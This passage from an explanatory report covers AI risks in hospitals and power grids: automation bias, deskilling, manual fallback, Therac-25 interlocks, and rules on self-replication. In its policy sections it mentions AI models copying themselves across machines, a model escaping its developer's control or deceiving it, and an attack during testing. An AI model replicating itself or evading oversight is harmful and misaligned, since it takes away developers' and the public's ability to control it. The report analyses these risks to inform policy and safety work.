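| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists sometimes departed from the AI's suggestions, but this made them less accurate overall. They correctly rated about a fifth of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion and misrated about a fifth of those with a right one. Because most suggestions were right, at these rates they would get about 62% of the 40 mammograms right, compared with 70% for someone who accepted every suggestion.

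*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. A 30% error rate is also high. With a better system, radiologists would have fewer errors to catch but also less reason to look for them. And since nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, the experiment can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

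Some of the wrong ratings would have led to unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, which looked at missed cancers. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these cases less closely. Telling radiologists to use their own judgement may not help much if the AI has already influenced where they look.

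Experience gave better protection against AI errors in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but they suggest that hospitals should be especially careful about leaving junior staff to check AI alone.

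Written advice can mislead people too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to judge the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to receive either unaltered advice or advice with errors deliberately added to three of the six cases.

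The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

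The trial shows that doctors do worse with wrong AI advice than with correct advice, but it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that they would do better with no advice. The doctors also didn't see patients in person, which might have made them doubt the wrong advice.

Better design may recover some of the loss. Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability the system assigns to each answer, according to the Radiological Society of North America. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a related idea on 72 doctors who had also had AI training. Half saw ChatGPT-5.1's general accuracy, plus a score and a red, yellow or green light for its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

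The lights came from three language models of different families. This setup may make the result look better than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the other models had no particular reason to agree with those errors. Several models often make the same mistake on their own. The light could then be green, and doctors might trust the wrong answer even more.

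### Whether doctors get worse without the AI

Someone who takes over from a machine also needs to be able to do its job. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

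Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Inexperience does not explain the drop, because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, and Margaret Zhou, in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), points out that the study did not report how long they spent looking. The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted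 for age and sex but could not rule out other differences.

These explanations are more plausible because doctors in the study found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies on days when the AI was on, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Either the AI made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or something else had lowered detection on all days. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy also hardly changed.

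*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period with AI and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from the initial share.

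Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. But in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors who worked in rooms with and without AI over the same three years, and their detection without AI did not decline. However, practice over those three years could have improved their detection enough to hide a loss.

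The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss either. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say studies of the question differ too much to support definite conclusions. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for deskilling. A hospital could at least have its doctors work without AI on some days and track how much they find.

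### When there is no time to decide

Even a skilled person who notices the problem can be too slow. Relays act within about a tenth of a second. In the earlier example of a grid that suddenly ran 5% short of power, customers would begin to lose supply after about three seconds. An operator who needs a minute to read the alarm, work out the cause and choose a response would be 20 times too slow. In the Iberian blackout, the grid lost its last link to France 27 seconds after it lost the transformer near Granada.

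Requiring a person to approve each action would not make AI safer when a power grid needs a response faster than a person can check it. Either the software would wait for approval while the grid failed, or the person would click "approve" without checking. Approval without checking could be worse than no approval, because the log would record the decision as a human's.

The number of decisions can be as much of a problem as their speed. A platform that adjusts 10,000 home batteries every five minutes makes 2,000 decisions a minute, and nobody can review them one by one.

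People can still control fast software by deciding beforehand what it may do. Engineers already do this when they choose a relay's settings, which they can take days to do. Having people approve each action suits slower work, such as deciding which equipment to take out of service next week.

An operator can also watch fast software and switch it off, provided it can't do too much damage first. Suppose a grid has 1,000 megawatts in reserve, and an operator needs five minutes to notice a fault and stop the controller. The controller must not be able to disconnect more than 200 megawatts a minute. If ten companies use the same controller and all ten copies fail together, each copy's limit must be 20 megawatts a minute. No company can work out that limit by looking only at its own equipment, so somebody has to set it for the whole grid.

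### Digital darkness

Sometimes the AI stops working along with the systems around it. This can happen in what ECRI calls digital darkness, when a hospital suddenly loses its electronic systems and patient information. Natural disasters and suppliers' outages can cause it, as well as attacks and software faults, so even a hospital with excellent security needs a plan. According to Digital Health Insights' *Chatbots, cyber shutdowns ranked the highest patient safety risks in 2026* (2026), clinicians lose access to medication histories, laboratory results and treatment plans, and have to work longer hours using unfamiliar procedures.

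ECRI recommends written downtime procedures, reliable data backups, and staff training and drills. The advice is sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how much harm drills prevent. ECRI's sources don't compare hospitals that hold drills with similar hospitals that don't.

The kind of drill also affects what a hospital learns. In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through an imaginary outage and may discover that nobody knows who can order the switch to paper. They won't discover that the night staff can't find the forms, or that the laboratory takes three times as long to report results by phone. To find problems like these, a ward has to work without its computers for a few hours, with extra staff on hand, and record what goes wrong.

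Losing only the AI can also be a serious problem if the hospital has cut staff to match the work it saves. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44.2%. If a screening programme cut its radiologists by the same proportion and then lost the AI for a month, the remaining staff could do 56% of the readings needed for two radiologists to see every mammogram. They could read every mammogram once and about one in nine a second time, but they would no longer have the AI to select which mammograms needed a second reading.

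### Running a grid by hand

Grid operators depend on an energy management system, which is software for monitoring the network and controlling equipment remotely. NERC analysed 521 reported problems with these systems from October 2013 to April 2019, nearly two a week. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number may be higher. Control rooms evidently get some practice at coping with faults in this software, although the operators in Ohio in 2003 did not know theirs had failed.

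Losing both the main system and its backup would be much harder to manage. Industry experts considered how utilities could keep operating in that case, and called their answer a "spare tire" approach, in *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), a document from the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an association of transmission companies. It draws on the experts' more than 200 years of combined experience, which is useful for planning but is not a test. FERC (the US federal energy regulator) and NERC (2017) studied the related problem of how losing control-room computers would affect efforts to restore power after a blackout.

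Operating a grid manually takes people in the right places, and Ukraine had them after the 2015 attack. A utility would need 1,200 people to keep two at each of 200 substations around the clock in three shifts. If it had cut its field staff to 100, it could cover only 16 substations.

People cannot operate some new services manually. No crew can visit a million home batteries, so each battery needs a simple built-in rule for what to do when it loses contact with the control software. Under that rule, the batteries should reduce their output gradually and at slightly different times. If a million batteries were each supplying 5 kilowatts and all stopped at once, the grid would lose 5,000 megawatts.

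### What the Therac-25 lost

People can be inattentive, slow or absent, so engineers also use safeguards that work without them. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold in the 1980s, shows what can happen when a manufacturer removes such safeguards. The machine could treat patients directly with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was safe only with the target in its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam from firing if the equipment was in the wrong position. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied on software instead.

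Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced the causes in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program did not register it, and the machine fired the strong beam used for X-rays without the target in place.

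The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Its operators saw error messages often and could dismiss many of them with one key. This operator pressed the key, and the patient received a second overdose. The last of the six accidents, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program skipped a safety check each time a counter returned to zero, which happened once every 256 passes.

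Fixing the software fault that caused the Tyler accidents would not have prevented the one in Yakima. A hardware interlock could have prevented them all, because it checks only whether the target is in place, whatever the software error. The Therac-20 had the Tyler fault too, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so the fault hurt nobody and went unnoticed. Years of safe operation with interlocks were therefore poor evidence that the software was safe without them.

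A utility could make the same mistake with AI. A manager who saw only that the *FLARE* tests ended without accidents might decide that the guard, the program that blocked the unsafe actions, was an unnecessary expense. Recording every action the guard blocks would show how often it is needed.

### Limits, staged updates and backups

A good limit on an AI system has its own sensors and runs on equipment the AI can't change. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA in the United States, ASD's ACSC in Australia and other government agencies, lists the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of AI in industrial equipment. It also lists drift, in which a model gradually stops matching the process it is meant to represent. A fixed limit on voltage or power still works when the model has drifted.

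Limits can themselves be wrong. The California inverters that disconnected because of a false frequency reading were obeying a safety limit.

Hard limits also require a quantity that a device can measure. A drug pump can block any dose above a maximum, but no device can detect that a sepsis score is too low for a particular patient. For diagnosis, a hospital could have doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This would use up some of the time the AI saves, so a hospital might do it only for the most dangerous conditions or for a random sample of patients.

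Staged updates, which go to a few sites first, are good at catching obvious faults such as CrowdStrike's but much worse at catching rare ones. Suppose an update harms one patient in 10,000, and the supplier tries it at five hospitals that each treat 20,000 patients a year. Those hospitals would together see about ten cases a year, so a two-week trial would have only about a one in three chance of including at least one. Similarly, a trial of grid software in April is a poor test of how it will handle a heatwave in August.

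The old version should stay available so that a site can return to it quickly, but it is a poor backup if both versions rely on the same network and that network fails. In Ohio, the backup alarm server failed soon after the main one. A backup is more useful when it works differently from the main system and depends on different things. A hospital, for example, could keep a recent copy of every patient's medicines and allergies on a computer that works without the network, with a printer beside it.

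## Whether current rules cover these risks

Some organisations must by law take precautions like these, but for many others they are only advice. The legal duties depend on whether a company trains AI models, runs a transmission grid or sells medical devices. As of early December 2026, these are the main binding rules in the United States and the European Union:

| Rule | Who must comply | Since | Main gap |
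|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | AI developers | August 2025 | Smaller models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | January 2026 | Smaller models |
| NERC's standard on changes to control systems | Operators of the high-voltage grid | July 2016 | Local networks and home devices |
| US medical device law, with advance approval of planned updates | Makers of medical devices | December 2022 for planned updates | Much hospital software |
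| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses in electricity supply | Suppliers and users | From December 2027 | Tools with no safety function |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk medical devices | Makers and users | From August 2028 | Software that is not a device |

None of these rules limits how many hospitals or utilities may depend on the same model. AI developers wrote the most specific rules on self-replication, and the two best-known developers have since loosened theirs.

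### Developers' thresholds for self-replication

Anthropic published the first version of its voluntary safety policy in September 2023. One of its thresholds was for autonomous replication and adaptation, the abilities that METR had described. If a model reached that threshold, the policy automatically required Anthropic to apply a higher standard of security and control, which it calls ASL-3.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the higher standard would no longer apply automatically. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since decided that replication at the level it first considered did not call for ASL-3.

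Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The thresholds in the July version concern chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. None is about self-replication. The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest, but it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A small model that spread across television boxes would meet neither condition.

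According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the rewrite also ended Anthropic's broader promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause at other times.

Anthropic's reason for dropping this commitment is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose exchange with Dario Amodei appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, counts the change among the company's failings. Amodei replies by pointing to costly decisions such as delaying Mythos and supporting California's SB 53.

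The argument about competitors may justify refusing to pause alone, but it does not explain why the thresholds omit replication. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, so Anthropic could have recommended a replication threshold for the industry without promising to follow it alone.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. The new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication among the "research categories", which could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger meets those criteria if it is plausible, measurable,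 severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

Mowshowitz strongly disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought replication was clearly mature enough to track, and pointed out that AISI had that same week published RepliBench, its tests of the abilities replication requires. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises much of the document but calls the research categories good.

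OpenAI's decision was easier to defend in 2025, when AISI had just concluded that none of the models it tested was a credible threat. A year later, Palisade measured rapid progress on a single replication test, so it is now hard to argue that nobody can measure the ability to replicate. OpenAI could still argue that severe harm is implausible because Palisade planted the weaknesses in its test.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the 2025 framework had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). This matters to hospitals because fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose such as writing clinical notes, can change how the model behaves.

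Anthropic may now have to do more under another of its thresholds. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the company said in a stock market filing on November 10 that its threshold for automated AI research should be considered met. Its plans for that threshold include much stronger security and a central log of all important AI development work. Both would make it harder for a model to get its own weights out of the company, but neither would address open-weight models.

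### Laws on the most powerful models

Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime, so someone who releases an AI worm can go to prison. But no US federal law specifically requires AI developers to test for self-replication. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

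European law goes further. The AI Act's introductory text lists models that copy themselves among the risks to consider. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act sets no threshold for how well a model must replicate before its developer has to act.

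California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, if the escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model that copied itself to a thousand machines without injuring anyone might not count, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

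Both laws identify powerful models mainly by how much computing went into training them. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 27 billion weights, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would therefore need

6 × 27 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴

operations, which is below both limits. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment, has that many weights. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to recognise the danger.

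Bills in Congress would leave some of the same gaps. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. At the rental prices Palisade paid, training the 27-billion-weight model in the example would cost about $11 million to $18 million, which is below the bill's threshold, assuming the chips run at 40% of their top speed.

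The bill would give developers 15 days to report an incident and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow down or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the developer does not offer to others, so it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test and mainly involved a model OpenAI had not released. A developer also could not use its own off switch to stop copies on other people's machines.

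Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 2938, would have the government test advanced AI and report on dangers including self-replication. A third, the FRONTIER Act, is changing as its sponsors negotiate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. None of the three bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January will lapse, and the Democrats who take over both chambers would have to start again.

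### Grid standards and changing models

NERC's reliability standards have been mandatory in the United States since 2007. They cover the bulk power system, which generally means equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. They do not normally cover local distribution, where commercial software already controls home batteries and electric car chargers. The standards therefore largely exclude the platforms most likely to repeat a mistake across thousands of devices.

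The cybersecurity standards are narrower still, applying only to computers whose failure or misuse would harm the bulk grid within 15 minutes. They normally don't cover software that forecasts the next day's demand, although a bad enough forecast can also lead to outages.

NERC did not write these standards with AI in mind, and its papers on AI are advisory. The hardest standard to apply is CIP-010, which governs changes to control systems. A utility must keep a record, called a baseline, of the software on each important system. Before changing anything in the baseline, it must work out which security controls the change could affect, and afterwards check that they still work. Where technically feasible, it must also test changes to its most important systems first in a setting that resembles the real one.

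This procedure suits ordinary software because engineers can usually list what changed and work out what it affects. An update to an AI model may change billions of weights at once. The baseline would show a new version number, but nobody could tell from it how the model would behave. The utility could confirm that every password and firewall still worked and still miss that the model had begun to rank a critical alarm too low.

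Frequent updates make this worse. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every two weeks and a utility needs three weeks to test one. The utility must either skip some versions or install some without a full test. Skipping versions is safer if the old one works well, but it may leave the utility with a security flaw that the supplier has already fixed. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could change it before the utility has tested the new version.

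The record of changes would also miss drift. If a utility replaces its transformers, for example, a model that predicts equipment failures may become less accurate although its weights stay the same. To catch this, the utility has to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens.

The most detailed official guidance on these problems was issued by CISA and ASD's ACSC, with other agencies, in December 2025. It recommends regularly updating and checking models, and having a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, but a person can't react in time when the grid needs a response within a second.

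Some of the most useful advice is for utilities to ask suppliers, in their contracts, to disclose which products contain AI and where the models run, to warn the utility if a model may give improper advice, and to let it switch AI features off. None of this is compulsory. A large utility may be able to insist on these terms, but a rural cooperative buying the same product probably has to accept the standard contract.

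State regulators could cover some of what NERC does not, because they oversee the companies that run local networks. New York audited utilities' use of AI and warned about growing dependence on it, and Arizona has opened an inquiry. Audits and inquiries can reveal which utilities share a supplier, but they don't require utilities to limit what the software can do.

### Medical devices and the software outside device law

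The FDA can partly address the problem of frequent updates by approving some changes to a device in advance, which US law has allowed since December 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

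A company might plan to retrain its software for new types of scanner, and promise to release a new version only if it still catches at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of scans. Approving such a plan in advance can prevent much harm, because otherwise a fault shared by hundreds of hospitals keeps affecting patients while the manufacturer waits for permission to fix it.

Advance approval works only for changes that someone has foreseen, and it depends on a good test. If a manufacturer tested every update on records like those that made Epic's first sepsis score inaccurate, each new version could pass while missing the same patients, so the FDA would have to examine the test as closely as the product.

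Much hospital software falls outside device law and needs no FDA authorisation. Clinical decision support software is exempt only if it is meant for health professionals rather than patients, lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, and does not analyse medical images or signals.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position on decision support software. Under its 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a professional several options to be exempt from device rules. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce these rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

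The change is sensible in one respect, because listing bad options just to avoid regulation would help nobody. But the exemption depends on professionals checking the software's reasoning, and automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, makes that check unreliable. The legal test is whether a doctor could review the recommendation, but patients need to know whether doctors actually do. Review is even harder during an urgent alarm, when a nurse with minutes to act may not have time for it.

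Device manufacturers must also report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Makers of exempt software do not have to, which adds to the gaps in the incident data.

### Europe's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, or if it is part of a medical device that an outside body must assess. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

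The duties for electricity were due to take effect in August 2026 and those for medical devices in August 2027. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively, after delays to the technical standards that explain how to comply. Companies have some reason to want those standards first, since two suppliers could otherwise interpret "accurate" quite differently. But the postponement leaves electricity without the new duties for another 16 months and medical devices for another year.

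Other laws apply in the meantime. European medical device law requires an independent assessment of most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. Under the NIS2 directive, larger energy companies and hospitals must manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents, whether or not AI is involved.

Even after 2028, the new duties won't cover some systems. Under the Act's introductory text, a safety component is one that protects people or the infrastructure itself, so a program that forecasts demand or buys power probably won't count. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their makers later change the design significantly, although systems for public authorities have a later deadline. A supplier could therefore save money by leaving an old model unchanged, which is a bad incentive given how slowly hospitals replaced Epic's first sepsis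 score.

The Act handles updates much as the FDA does. A change does not require a new assessment if the supplier described it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

### What each view would add

People who worry most about self-replication tend to want tests before a model's release and a way to stop it afterwards. Those who worry about repeated faults would put more effort into finding errors at hospitals and utilities. Those who expect ordinary defences to work would spend the money on security and recovery, and avoid rules that slow down useful AI. Here are some of the main options:

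| Measure | Who would pay | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory replication tests before release | AI developers | Models from countries without the rule |
| Government power to order a shutdown | Developers and their customers | Copies on other people's machines |
| Better security on household devices | Device makers and buyers | Devices already sold |
| Local tests and compulsory incident reports | Hospitals, utilities and suppliers | Faults nobody recognises |
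| Advance approval of planned updates | Suppliers and regulators | Changes nobody foresaw |
| Money for manual fallback and recovery | Taxpayers and customers | Quiet errors, such as a risk score that is too low |

Testing for replication is cheap. At Palisade's prices, a hundred one-hour runs would cost $500 to $800 for the target machine, plus the cost of running the agent and the salaries of the people who design the test. Deciding what to do if the model succeeds is harder. A developer that withholds a model's weights loses the benefits of releasing them, and defenders lose a tool they could have used. If a competitor abroad releases a similar model a few months later, the restriction will have delayed access by only those months.

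Better security for household devices has fewer drawbacks. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix security flaws in their products from December 2027. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic also wants stronger security. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the company's warning, according to Geo News. Even if he is right, safer devices would be worth having, because criminals already use insecure ones for ordinary botnets. Buyers would pay slightly more, and the old devices could take a decade to disappear.

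The most useful addition to current rules on repeated faults would probably be compulsory incident reports that name the model and its version. Without the version number, a regulator could receive 50 complaints about one fault and treat them as 50 separate problems. A register of these reports could also show how many hospitals depend on a single supplier. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. The EU already supervises technology suppliers that are critical to its banks, and could do the same for suppliers critical to hospitals and grids.

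Local testing costs more, and small hospitals would struggle most to pay for it. If each model takes 100 hours a year to check, a hospital that uses ten models needs about half of one employee's time. A chain of 20 hospitals could share much of that work, but an independent hospital would have to do it all or give up some of the software. Regulators could reduce the burden by paying regional centres to test common products, as long as each hospital still checked the results on some of its own patients.

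Developers and their supporters worry that 50 sets of state rules would slow AI development without making AI much safer. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The reworked version would override only weaker state laws, so companies would still have to comply with stricter ones. States could still fill gaps in federal law, but this would mean more paperwork and perhaps some delay.

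A government power to shut down AI could also disrupt hospitals. If a developer's model began attacking other companies, the government might have good reason to order it offline. But if a thousand hospitals used that model to write notes or check prescriptions, they would all lose it on the same day. The AI Kill Switch Act proposes a graduated response that starts with slowing a system down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That would help only if the developer could restrict the dangerous use without disconnecting the hospitals, or if the hospitals had practised working without the model.
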